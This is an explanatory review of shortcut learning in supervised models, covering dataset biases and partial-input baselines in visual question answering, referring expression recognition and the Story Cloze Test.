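# Shortcut learning in supervised models: evidence from visual question answering, referring expressions and story endings

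## The three tasks and what counts as a shortcut

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on test data resembling the training data but fails where the intended rule would still work. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers found that much of neural networks' success on three tests of language understanding came from regularities in the datasets. In visual question answering, a model answers questions about photographs. In the referring expression task, it identifies the object in a photograph that a phrase refers to. In the story ending task, it chooses the right ending for a short story from two options.

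### Supervised training and its usual test

The models in these studies mostly learned by supervised training, that is, from examples with the correct output attached. Take n examples, each an input x with its correct output y. A model f, which is a function with many adjustable numbers inside it, produces an output f(x), and a loss function ℓ turns the mismatch between f(x) and y into a number. Training adjusts the model to make the average of those numbers small:

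average loss = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

A typical question-answering model of 2015 assigned a probability to each of the 1,000 most common answers. Its loss was cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct answer. A probability of 0.9 on the correct answer gives a loss of about 0.1, while 0.1 gives about 2.3.

The formula does not specify how the model should arrive at its output. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, illustrates this with a model that learns to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The model receives labelled photographs but no definition of a waterbird. If nearly all the waterbirds in the photographs are on water, a rule based on the background lowers the average loss almost as much as a rule based on the bird, because the few exceptions have little effect on the average.

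Researchers then test the model on examples it has not seen. Usually they shuffle their data and split it at random into a training set and a test set, so that both follow the same statistics. This is an in-distribution test, often labelled "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). It exposes a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a pattern running through the whole collection, because the random split leaves that pattern in both sets. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which proposes a different way of training, stresses that data do not come shuffled in nature and that shuffling them destroys information about how they change from one source to the next. An out-of-distribution test keeps the task the same but systematically changes the statistics.

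### Questions about photographs

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known version of visual question answering. A system receives a photograph and a free-form question in English and returns a short answer. The dataset has about 614,000 questions on 204,721 photographs from Microsoft COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes in which people have outlined and named the objects. A smaller part uses clip-art scenes. The question writers had instructions to ask only questions that require the image. The intended rule is therefore to find the relevant evidence in the picture and base the answer on it, which researchers call grounding.

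Ten other people answered each question, and they often disagreed, so the score gives partial credit:

accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)

Suppose the question asks for the colour of a wall, and six people answer "white", three "tan" and one "off-white". By the formula, "white" and "tan" both earn full marks and "off-white" earns a third. The official score then averages the formula over all ten ways of leaving one person out, to keep machine scores comparable with human ones. "White" still earns 1, but "tan" drops to 0.9, since three of the ten groups contain only two people who said it, and "off-white" drops to 0.3. An answer must match a person's answer exactly, apart from capitals, punctuation, articles and the spelling of numbers. *StaR-KVQA* (October 2025), a paper on questions that need outside knowledge, still used the same formula.

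People who see the image score only 83.3% by this measure, though they exceed 95% on yes/no questions. Opposite answers can both score well, because three people saying "yes" is enough for full or nearly full credit even when seven say "no". *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey of the early datasets, calculates that a system answering "yes" to every yes/no question scores 71%, where one would hope for about 50%. A score in the seventies on those questions is therefore little better than always answering "yes".

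### The object a phrase picks out

In referring expression recognition, the system receives a photograph and a phrase and must return the object the phrase describes, usually as a rectangular box around it. Distractors, which are other objects of the same category as the target, make the task hard. *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (2016) gives the example of a photograph of three giraffes. "The spotted giraffe" doesn't identify one of them, since all three have spots, but "the giraffe with lowered head" does. The intended rule is to use the whole phrase to tell the target from its distractors.

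Most work on referring expressions uses three datasets, all built on COCO photographs that contain several objects of one category. The descriptions in RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ come from a two-player game. One player described a marked object, and the other, who saw only the photograph and the description, tried to click on it. Both earned points for a correct click. In RefCOCO+, players were also banned from using words for location. Mao, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions*, collected Google-Ref, also called RefCOCOg, without a game. One worker wrote a description at leisure and another checked it by clicking on the object, and the resulting descriptions read quite differently from those written for the game.

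| | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | Google-Ref (RefCOCOg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phrase for the same giraffe | "giraffe on left" | "giraffe with lowered head" | "an adult giraffe scratching its back with its horn" |
| Average length in words | 3.61 | 3.53 | 8.43 |
| Number of phrases | 142,209 | 141,564 | 104,560 |
| Objects of the target's category in the image | two or more | two or more | two to four |

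A predicted box is scored by its intersection over union, which is the area it shares with the true box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. The prediction counts as correct if this ratio exceeds 0.5. A box of the right size that sits a quarter of its width too far to the left scores 0.75/1.25 = 0.6 and passes, while one that sits a third of its width too far to the left scores exactly 0.5 and fails.

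Many studies make the task easier by giving the system the true boxes of all the objects, so that it only has to choose among them. The best model of Mao and colleagues found the right object on the Google-Ref test set 60.6% of the time with true boxes and 44.6% with detector-proposed boxes. Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018), in *Visual Referring Expression Recognition*, use the true boxes and report precision@k, the share of test cases in which the target is among the system's k highest-ranked boxes. Precision@1 is ordinary accuracy. When an image has only two or three plausible candidates, a high score is much easier to get on precision@2 than on precision@1, so comparing two precision figures requires knowing k for each.

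The split between training and test data also varies. The original Google-Ref split assigned objects at random, so one object in a photograph could be in the training set and another in the test set. Cirik and colleagues used a later split in which no photograph appears in both sets, though both sets still take their photographs from the same collection and their phrases from the same procedure.

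### The right ending

Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) proposed the Story Cloze Test in *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*. ("Cloze" is the old name for a fill-in-the-blank exercise.) The input is a four-sentence story and two candidate endings, and the output is a choice between the endings. In one example, Karen gets a roommate in her first year of college. The roommate invites her to a concert in a nearby city, Karen happily agrees, and the show is exhilarating. The endings are "Karen became good friends with her roommate" and "Karen hated her roommate". Both make sense by themselves, as the writers were required to ensure, so the intended rule is to work out which one follows from the story.

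The score is accuracy, the number of correct choices divided by the number of cases. Always choosing the first ending gives 51%. People score 100%, partly because the designers started with 13,500 cases and kept only the 3,742 on which three checkers all agreed about both endings. They wrote that any model doing well on the test was "demonstrating some level of deeper story understanding". In support, they reported results for nine simple or then-current models. Eight scored between 47% and 56% on the test set, and the best scored 58.5%. This is decent evidence that those nine methods do not solve the test, but some other shallow method might.

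The official training set for this test consists of some 49,000 complete five-sentence stories, with no wrong endings. *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) also points out that each training story, including its ending, was written by one person, whereas the "right" endings in the test were written by people adding a fifth sentence to someone else's four. A model trained on the official stories therefore faces a mild out-of-distribution test. *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* (2018) reports that many groups avoided this problem by training on the validation set, a batch of two-ending cases meant for tuning. The designers had split their 3,742 cases at random into validation and test sets, so the training and test examples then shared all their statistics, as is usual.

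### Stars, moons and three ways to be right

The definition of a shortcut above follows *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which explains it with a toy problem. A small neural network learns to sort pictures into stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The in-distribution test pictures follow the same arrangement, and the network sorts them easily.

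At least three rules would produce that result. The network could classify objects by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars), or by location alone. All three rules give the right answers on the in-distribution test, so the score doesn't show which one the network learned. Geirhos and colleagues then showed the network stars and moons in other positions, and its accuracy fell to that of random guessing because it had learned to classify them by location.

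The out-of-distribution test in this example exposes the location shortcut only because it changes the objects' positions. If the experimenters had varied the objects' size and left their positions alone, a pixel-counting network would have failed and the location network would have passed. Each such test excludes only the rules that depend on what it changes.

The example also shows how shortcuts differ from overfitting. A network that had memorised individual training pictures would fail on new pictures with the same layout, so an ordinary test set would catch it. A shortcut does generalise, but not in the way people intended. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is a human judgement, because nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the proper basis for the decision. Someone who cared about position would call the location rule correct.

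### Priors and artifacts belong to data, shortcuts to models

Agrawal and colleagues already noticed that one can answer "What color is the banana?" with "yellow" without looking. This answer relies on a language prior, P(A|Q), which is the probability of answer A given only the text of question Q. It differs from P(A), the overall frequency of the answer. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that, in the original VQA data, the answer is "yes" for 98% of questions beginning "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those beginning "Is the man standing". Even if "yes" and "no" were equally common across the dataset, the opening words would still predict the answer.

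An annotation artifact is a pattern in a dataset caused by how people were asked to produce or select the examples. The term comes from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), which studies a related task. In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label. One worker, asked to contradict a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks, wrote that she is not taking money for any of them. Habits like this create patterns in the wording that let a simple classifier predict the label well without seeing the premise.

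Language priors and annotation artifacts only partly overlap. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those created by how the data is sampled. Bananas are mostly yellow outside any dataset, so that part of the language prior would remain even if data collection were perfect. Other parts may come from the choice of which questions to ask about which pictures, which would make them annotation artifacts too.

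Both are properties of the data, whether or not anyone trains a model on it. A prior causes trouble when a model uses it in place of the picture, but it is not a defect in itself, since a sensible person who could not see the banana would also guess yellow.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

It takes separate evidence to show that a dataset can be exploited, that a particular model exploits it, and that the model will fail elsewhere. Discussions of shortcuts tend to move from one claim to the next without it.

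The usual evidence that data can be exploited is a partial-input model, one trained and tested with a supposedly necessary part of the input removed. If a model that never sees the photograph answers many questions correctly, the questions must contain information about the answers. But as *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) observes, this model's success does not show what a separate model trained with the photograph does. A partial-input model's failure does not prove that the data is free of shortcuts either, because *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) found patterns that appear only when both parts of the input are present. In one of its cases from natural language inference, similar training examples that mention a camera in the premise and a crying child in the hypothesis are all labeled "contradiction". The hypothesis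 alone does not determine the label, but a model can predict it from the two mentions together without inferring how the sentences relate.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model trained on exploitable data actually ignores the context. On a standard inference dataset, their partial-input model reached 70% and their full-input model 91%. They then picked examples from this dataset and a related one that a partial-input model or a simple word-counting model had got right. In 600 of them, they rewrote the context so that the correct label changed, but kept the sentence that the partial-input model sees. A model relying on that sentence alone would have repeated its old answer, which was now wrong. The full-input model was right on 75% to 90% of the rewritten examples in seven of the eight kinds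 of edit, and on 42% in the remaining kind, where "neutral" should have become "entailment". The model therefore mostly used the context despite the exploitable data, though the 42% makes the title's "they don't" too strong. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude more carefully that a strong partial-input result is a warning that a full-input model might be ignoring the context, but cannot prove that it is.

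A shortcut causes failure on new data only when it no longer predicts the right answer there. Geirhos and colleagues cite a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, in part from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. This worked reasonably well on scans from the same hospitals, but the network performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals, where the link between token and disease no longer held. Poor performance on new scans does not prove that a model used a shortcut, however, because the scans may be blurrier or the cases rarer.

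## Regularities found by auditing the datasets

The simplest way to find out whether a dataset can be exploited is to count its questions, phrases and answers, without training a model. Because the people who built these datasets described how they collected them, an auditor can often trace an odd count to the step that produced it.

### Questions from people who could see the picture

Goyal and colleagues report that in the original VQA data, "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scores 87%. This score is calculated with a partial-credit formula, so the share of those questions where most people said "yes" may be somewhat lower. Agrawal and colleagues report that "2" makes up about 26% of all numerical answers.

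Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, wrote the questions, each about an image they were shown. In pilot studies, Agrawal and colleagues had asked for questions that a toddler, an alien or a "smart robot" would find hard. They chose the robot because it led to the most interesting and diverse questions. Workers also saw the questions already asked about their image, so that they wouldn't repeat them.

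All this was meant to produce varied questions that depend on the image, but it had a side effect. People who are looking at a picture ask about what they see in it. Goyal and colleagues call this visual priming, and credit Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), in *Yin and Yang*, with pointing it out. Someone looking at a clock tower may ask whether there is a clock tower in the picture. Someone looking at a kitchen without one has no reason to, so the question itself is evidence about the answer. Bayes' rule shows how strong that evidence can be:

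odds of "yes" given the question = odds that a picture has a clock × (how often people ask when there is one / how often they ask when there is none)

In VQA, the answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time, which is odds of 49 to 1. If 1 picture in 100 has a clock, the odds of a clock being there are 1 to 99, so people would have to ask the question 49 × 99, or about 4,850, times as often for a picture with a clock as for one without.

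Priming sometimes favours "no". Zhang and colleagues counted answers in the clip-art part of VQA and found 22 questions beginning "are there leaves on", for which answering "no" scores 98%. People asked about leaves when a tree had none, because a leafy tree is unremarkable. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the same explanation, that people ask about what stands out to them, which can include something missing.

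The library of figures and objects used in the clip-art scenes also skews the answers, regardless of what the askers pay attention to. It contains no open doors and no rain, so the answer to "Is the door open?" and "Is it raining?" is always "no".

If priming comes from seeing the picture, hiding the picture should weaken it. *Visual Dialog* (2016) reports less of this bias in a dataset that also uses COCO photographs, but whose questioners did not see them. The comparison supports the explanation but does not quite isolate it, because the questioners also had a different purpose. They were trying to build a mental image of the scene, whereas the VQA workers were trying to stump a robot.

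Agrawal and colleagues tested whether people need the image by asking them to answer the questions without it. These people scored 41% overall and 68% on yes/no questions, slightly worse than the 71% for always saying "yes". Agrawal and colleagues correctly concluded that common sense alone is not enough. But the people guessing had only their general knowledge and could not know how often each answer occurs in this dataset, which a model learns from its training examples.

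### Why evening out the answers would not help

About 59% of the answers to VQA's yes/no questions are "yes". Making "yes" and "no" equally common would even out the overall answer distribution, P(A), but Goyal and colleagues point out that it would leave the language prior, P(A|Q), in place.

Suppose a small hypothetical dataset has 100 questions beginning "Is there a clock" and 253 beginning "Is the man standing", with the answer frequencies found in VQA: 98% "yes" for the clock questions and 69% "no" for the standing questions. About 98 + 78 = 176 of the 353 answers are then "yes", which is half, so the overall answer distribution P(A) is flat. But answering "yes" to every clock question and "no" to every standing question gets about 98 + 175 = 273 right, or 77%, without seeing a picture.

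Entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, expresses the same thing. Before the guesser reads the question, the entropy of the answer, H(A), is 1 bit, the maximum for two possible answers. After the guesser reads the opening words, the average entropy, H(A|Q), is only 0.68 bits. The repair has to raise H(A|Q) so that answering requires information from the image. Goyal and colleagues therefore balanced VQA v2, their second version of the dataset, question by question.

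Zhang and colleagues measured the gap on real questions. For the yes/no questions about clip-art scenes, always answering "yes" scored 68.7%. They then made a table of the most common answer for each four-word opening in the training questions. Answering the test questions from this table scored 75.1%, with the extra 6.4 points coming from P(A|Q).

They also looked for pairs of scenes in which the same question has opposite answers. In the original test set, 93% of the questions had no such pair. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a question asked only once cannot have a pair, whatever the askers' habits.

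### Which objects people described

For referring expressions, the skew begins with the selection of objects. To build Google-Ref, Mao and colleagues selected an object only if the photograph contained two to four objects of its type and its bounding box covered at least 5% of the image. Both conditions are sensible, since "the dog" would be a sufficient description if the photograph had only one dog, and a tiny object is hard to describe or click on. But under the first condition, objects of types that rarely appear in groups are rarely selected.

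Cirik and colleagues found that 43 of 90 object categories in COCO are targets less than 1% of the times they occur in images. The total of 90 is doubtful, since Mao and colleagues put it at 80, but even if all ten extra categories are among the 43, 33 of 80 remain. A system that learns these categories can almost rule out their members before it reads the phrase. Cirik and colleagues attribute this to the rule requiring several objects of a type. The minimum size probably contributes too, because it excludes things that are usually small in photographs.

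This regularity plays the same part as the language prior in VQA, with the roles of image and text reversed. Mao and colleagues choose a region R of image I for phrase S by Bayes' rule:

p(R|S, I) ∝ p(S|R, I) × p(R|I)

The first factor on the right is how well the phrase suits the region. The second, p(R|I), is how likely the region is to be a target at all, given only the image. Mao and colleagues treated p(R|I) as equal for all regions and wrote that the way they built the dataset made this approximately true. That may well hold among the objects that passed their selection rule. But in the version of the task with true boxes, the system chooses among all the annotated objects in the photograph, including those the rule excluded, and p(R|I) is far from equal across that larger set.

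### Long phrases and few distractors

The three datasets in the RefCOCO family share their source of photographs but not their instructions, and the differences show in the counts. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models*, and Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ref-Adv*, give these figures for the validation and test sets:

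| | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | Google-Ref (RefCOCOg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of distractors | 3.99 | 3.96 | 1.64 |
| Phrases with an explicit negation | 0.99% | 3.36% | 1.41% |
| Different words used | 3,525 | 4,387 | 5,050 |
| Phrases with label errors | 3,054 of 21,586 (14%) | 5,201 of 21,373 (24%) | 675 of 14,498 (5%) |

RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ come close to a controlled comparison. They have the same number of images, nearly the same number of target objects and equally short phrases, but RefCOCO+ players could not use location words such as "left". They used about a quarter more distinct words than RefCOCO players and more than three times as many negations, presumably because they had to find other ways to describe the objects.

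Google-Ref's phrases are also longer because of its instructions. Mao and colleagues learned from RefCOCO's creators that its rules rewarded concise descriptions given in limited time, whereas they themselves had encouraged rich and natural ones. Google-Ref's phrases have fewer distractors to exclude, as one would expect from a rule that allows at most four objects of a type, so their length does not necessarily make it the harder test. With one distractor, a single distinguishing detail is enough. If a photograph shows an adult giraffe and a calf, the word "adult" in "an adult giraffe scratching its back with its horn" identifies the target, and a system could ignore the rest. Dong and colleagues call this a "grounding shortcut". They find that most cases across the three datasets have only one distractor, so RefCOCO is open to the same shortcut despite its higher average number of distractors.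 A minority of crowded photographs must be raising that average.

### Label errors

Chen and colleagues also checked the phrases by hand. They counted three kinds of error: typing mistakes, phrases that do not match the marked object, and badly drawn boxes. They do not explain why RefCOCO+ has the highest error rate. A plausible reason is that its annotators could not use location words, the easiest way to identify an object unambiguously.

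A model can score above 76% on RefCOCO+ even though 24% of its cases are faulty. CogVLM-Grounding, one of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, scored 88.6% on the whole dataset and 91.4% after they removed the faulty cases, which implies a score of about 80% on the faulty cases themselves. Either many of the errors are harmless, as typing mistakes often are, or the model had learned the dataset's quirks. Across all the models and all three datasets, cleaning raised scores by only 1.6 to 3.1 points.

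Label errors differ from shortcuts in that a model can exploit them only if they follow a pattern that also appears in the training data. Random errors lower every model's score and make small differences between high scores hard to interpret. In response, some recent work has moved to other benchmarks, according to *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025). *Interpretable Zero-shot Referring Expression Comprehension with Query-driven Scene Graphs* (2026) still reports results on all three datasets and counts label errors as part of the performance ceiling.

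### One writer, two instructions

The designers of the Story Cloze Test wanted to avoid the failure of an earlier test, the Narrative Cloze Test, in which a system ranks guesses for an event missing from a chain of events. Mostafazadeh and colleagues report that researchers had begun to optimise for that test itself, and that ranking events by how common they are, with "X said" at the top, worked extremely well. One of the precautions they took in the new test was to have the same person write both endings of a story, so that a system could not pick the right ending by recognising its writer.

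For each story, one person saw the first four sentences and wrote a "right" ending that made the story coherent and a "wrong" ending that made it incoherent. Schwartz and colleagues compared these endings with each other and with the original endings, whose writers had composed the whole story. Original endings average 11 words, right endings 8.75 and wrong endings 8.47. Original and right endings contain more pronouns than wrong ones. They also tend to be more enthusiastic, with more exclamation marks, while wrong endings use more negative words such as "hates". "And" is most common in original endings and least common in wrong ones.

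The precaution failed because it controlled for the writer and not for the instruction. As a rough model, take the length of an ending to be a sum:

length = writer's habit + effect of the instruction + chance

When one person writes both endings, subtracting one length from the other cancels the writer's habits and leaves the effect of the instruction, which averages 8.75 − 8.47 = 0.28 words. The same holds for pronouns and negative words. The same-author design strengthens the case that the instructions caused the differences, because it rules out the most obvious alternative, differences between writers. Selection may also have contributed, since the designers kept only cases on which all their checkers agreed, which would favour wrong endings that are easy to spot.

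Schwartz and colleagues also suggest that writing a wrong ending puts people in a different state of mind. They point out that deceptive writing, like the wrong endings, has fewer pronouns and more negative words. They call the idea a hypothesis that needs more investigation, and the counts do not depend on it.

A gap of 0.28 words would seldom decide a single case, but a classifier can add up many such slight differences. The nine methods that the designers tried were unlikely to find them. The official training stories contain no wrong endings, so a method that learned from them could not learn how people write when asked for a wrong ending. The stories' original endings were also a poor guide to the right ones, because they were more than two words longer on average.

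Better instructions to the writers might have helped. Schwartz and colleagues contrast the story-ending test with COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), an earlier test of common sense whose designers told writers to be as brief as possible and to avoid proper names and slang. Schwartz and colleagues' story-ending classifier does barely better than chance on COPA, though COPA is also much smaller, with 1,000 examples.

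### Questions written by a program

Many newer tests use a program instead of people to write the questions. The program takes a list of the objects in a scene, with their positions and sizes, and fills in a template such as "How many chairs are in this room?" This removes the habits of individual writers, but the answers are still skewed.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined two visual question answering tests in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. VSI-Bench has questions about the layout of rooms shown in videos, and the answer to over half of its counting questions is "2". CV-Bench includes questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while bookcases are never closer in the 42 questions that mention them. This is presumably because bookcases stand against walls, while books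 also lie on tables.

Some of these regularities exist outside the dataset. Dishwashers vary little in size, so a model can estimate the size of one with little help from the video. Others come from sampling. In VSI-Bench questions about the order in which things appear, certain objects tend to occupy certain places, partly because several questions share one video. The causes resemble those in the older datasets. A program that writes questions from a list of the objects present produces questions about those objects, much as people do when they write questions about a photograph in front of them. A finite choice of scenes also favours some answers, as COCO's photographs and the clip-art library did.

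Training questions generated by the same template program have the same skew, so a model can learn it without seeing the test. Brown and colleagues measured how much of each test a text-only model can answer from such patterns.

### What counting cannot settle

Auditors find only the regularities they think to count. Zhang and colleagues grouped questions by their first four words, so they could detect a pattern in questions that begin "is there a fire" but not one where a word at the end of a long question predicts the answer. Grouping by longer openings would reveal more patterns, but each opening would occur less often, and counts based on a handful of questions are unreliable.

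Counting the data also cannot show how a model reaches its answers. On VQA's questions about clocks, a system that searches the photograph could score almost the same as one that answers "yes" as soon as it reads "Is there a clock". Telling them apart requires asking the question about photographs without clocks, which the question writers rarely did.

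## Models trained on only part of the input

A partial-input model is trained on a task without a part of the input that the task supposedly requires. Its score measures how well it can do the task with the rest. Such a model can pick up patterns that no auditor thought to count.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* describes the procedure in four steps. The researcher chooses which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a new model from scratch on the cut training examples, and tests it on the cut test examples. Retraining avoids a problem with blind tests, in which a model trained with photographs is tested without them. That model may do badly only because it has never seen an input without a photograph, even if the question contains all the information it needs.

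A partial-input model's score is informative only when compared with a baseline, from guessing at random or always giving the most common answer, and with the score of a similar model given the full input. A score well above the baseline shows that the data can be exploited without the missing part. The gap between the partial and full scores shows how much a model of this kind gains from that part. Dividing the partial score by the full score does not reliably give the share of the full model's success that comes from shortcuts, because the full model may reach the same right answers in a different way.

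### Questions without pictures

Agrawal and colleagues trained question-only models for the same paper that introduced the VQA dataset. The best of them read the question with an LSTM, a network that processes words in order and carries a memory from each word to the next. Its full-input counterpart combined the LSTM's output with features of the photograph from a network that had learned to recognise objects. These are their scores and those of some simpler methods, in per cent:

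| Input | All questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always "yes") | 29.7 | 70.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Question type only (its most common answer) | 37.5 | 71.0 | 35.8 | 9.4 |
| Photograph only | 28.1 | 64.0 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Question only | 50.4 | 78.4 | 34.7 | 30.0 |
| Question and photograph | 57.8 | 80.5 | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the photograph to the input raises the score by about 7 points overall, with a gain of about 2 points on yes/no and number questions and 13 on the rest. In a breakdown by opening words, the photograph raised the score on "what color" questions from 33.4% to 43.5%, left it at about 86% on "is there" questions, and lowered it from 43.8% to 40.3% on "how many" questions.

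The question-only model also scored about 10 points higher than the people who answered without the image, probably because it had learned the dataset's answer frequencies and they had not.

A small gain from adding the photograph does not show that the full-input model did not use it. The model may have relied mostly on the wording, or its image features may have been too crude to help. Agrawal and colleagues favour the second explanation for questions such as "how many", because their image features describe the scene as a whole, which helps with recognising a sport but not with counting.

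### Answers without questions

In a multiple-choice test, the candidate answers are part of the input and can reveal which one is correct. Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016), in *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, tested this on Visual7W, a dataset with four candidate answers to each question about a photograph. For each candidate, their model estimates the probability that the photograph, question and answer belong together, then picks the candidate with the highest probability. It represents the question and the answer each as an average of word vectors (lists of numbers that are similar for similar words), so it has no access to word order.

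They then trained versions of the model with parts of the input missing:

| Input | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 25.0 |
| Answers only | 52.9 |
| Answers and question | 58.5 |
| Answers and photograph | 63.8 |
| Answers, question and photograph | 67.1 |
| People | 96.0 |

The version given neither the photograph nor the question was right more than twice as often as chance. It scored slightly higher than an earlier published LSTM model that was given both, which scored 52.1%. The version that wasn't given the question beat the best previously published system, which scored 62.2% with all the inputs.

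People wrote the wrong answers for each question in Visual7W, and people write differently when they have to write something wrong. This plausibly explains the 52.9%, as it does the result for story endings. The 63.8% is harder to interpret, because a model can legitimately infer some answers from the image without the question. If the photograph shows someone on a surfboard and the candidates are "surfing", "singing", "working" and "playing", the model hardly needs the question.

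Jabri and colleagues concluded that the visual question answering systems of the time were not significantly better than systems designed to exploit dataset biases. Their breakdown by skill supports this for only some skills. On counting questions, the full model scored 56% and the version without the photograph scored 55%. The scores were 68% and 64% on "why" questions, and about 57% and 52% on colours and shapes. But on questions about what someone is doing, the photograph raised accuracy from 63% to 77%, so the full model clearly used it there.

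They offered two explanations for why their simple model outscored many complex ones. The best models of the time may have been the ones that best exploited shortcuts in the data, or all the models may have been too weak for the task and reached roughly the same limit in accuracy. The Visual7W scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Jabri and colleagues also trained the same versions on VQA and tested them on Visual7W. Compared with training on Visual7W itself, the full model's accuracy fell from 67.1% to 53.8%, that of the version without the photograph from 58.5% to 41.1%, and that of the version without the question from 63.8% to 29.4%, close to chance. Both datasets use COCO photographs, so unfamiliar pictures cannot explain the drop. Jabri and colleagues attribute the question-free version's drop to a difference in the answers. VQA's multiple-choice version draws its wrong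 answers from a common pool, so a model trained on it has no exposure to wrong answers written to fit the question. Most of what the version without the question had learned on Visual7W was therefore specific to how that dataset supplies its options.

### Phrases without grammar

For referring expressions, Cirik and colleagues started by damaging the phrase instead of removing it. They took two of the best systems of the time, both designed to use relations between objects. CMN splits a phrase into a target, a supporting object and the relation between them, as in "the cup" "on" "the table". LSTM+CNN-MIL scores pairs of objects, so that one object can help identify the other. Cirik and colleagues retrained both from scratch on altered phrases from Google-Ref, making the same alteration in the training and test sets. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the system's first choice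 was the target:

| Phrase | CMN | LSTM+CNN-MIL |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 70.5 | 68.4 |
| Words in random order | 67.5 | 63.0 |
| Nouns and adjectives only | 68.7 | 64.4 |
| Nouns only | 64.2 | 59.7 |
| Adjectives only | 58.5 | 53.3 |

Shuffling the words lowered the two systems' scores by 3.0 and 5.4 points. Deleting everything except nouns and adjectives lowered them by 1.8 and 4.0 points, although this removes the verbs and prepositions that usually express relations between objects. Deleting the nouns, which name the kind of object to look for, lowered scores the most, by 12.0 and 15.1 points. Cirik and colleagues kept the settings that worked best for normal phrases, so retuning might have made all these losses smaller.

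The experiment supports the conclusion that a system can do almost as well on this dataset without the structure of the phrase. This differs slightly from their conclusion that the systems do not strongly depend on that structure. A network trained only on scrambled phrases had to learn to do without word order, but one trained on normal phrases may have learned to use it. Testing whether it did requires scrambling the phrases given to a system after it has been trained on normal ones.

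The altered expressions also keep more information than they seem to. The shuffled phrase "giraffe head lowered with" still identifies the right giraffe. Word order matters only when the same words could describe two objects in the picture, such as a cup on a plate and a plate on a cup. Deleting prepositions leaves some spatial information, because "left" in "giraffe on left" is a noun and remains.

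### Photographs without phrases

Cirik and colleagues then removed the phrase altogether. Nobody can know which object a missing phrase describes, so a system without it should do no better than a random choice among the objects. They also built two simple networks, which they call Neural Sieves, to see how far shallow information can narrow down the candidates. The table gives precision@k, in per cent, for one, two and three guesses:

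| System | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.4 | 40.3 | 55.7 |
| CMN, photograph only | 41.1 | 73.1 | 88.5 |
| Sieve I (photograph only) | 40.1 | 71.2 | 86.6 |
| Sieves I and II together | 48.8 | 84.2 | 95.3 |
| CMN, photograph and phrase | 70.5 | 92.6 | 97.9 |

Sieve I never sees the phrase. For each box it takes a list of visual features from an object detector and five numbers for the position of the box and its share of the image area. It multiplies this list, r, by a matrix of learned weights, W, to get a score s = Wr. A softmax then turns the scores of all the boxes in the photograph into probabilities:

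probability of box i = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)]

Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the true target. In Cirik and colleagues' example, the phrase is "red luggage bottom left" and the photograph contains several suitcases, a backpack and a bench. Sieve I discards the backpack and the bench because an object that is the only one of its kind in a photograph is not a target in this dataset.

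Sieve II filters the remaining candidates, and it does use the phrase. An LSTM with attention, which gives some words more weight than others, turns the phrase into a list of numbers. The sieve converts the features of each box into a list of the same length, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, rescales the result and computes a score from it. A sigmoid function converts that score into a probability that the box contains an object of the target's category. Sieve II is therefore trained to recognize the target's category, not the target itself. In the example, it keeps all the suitcases and cannot identify the red one at the bottom left.

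The two sieves in sequence include the target among their top two boxes in 84.2% of cases. The paper's abstract wrongly attributes this figure to a system that predicts only the object's category.

Cirik and colleagues also point out that the target is among the photograph-only CMN's top two predictions more often (73.1%) than it is the full system's top prediction (70.5%). This comparison gives one system two guesses and the other only one. With one guess each, the full system is right 70.5% of the time and the photograph-only CMN 41.1%. With two guesses each, the figures are 92.6% and 73.1%. The better evidence for a flaw in the dataset is that the photograph-only CMN's one-guess accuracy of 41.1% is twice the 20.4% for a random choice.

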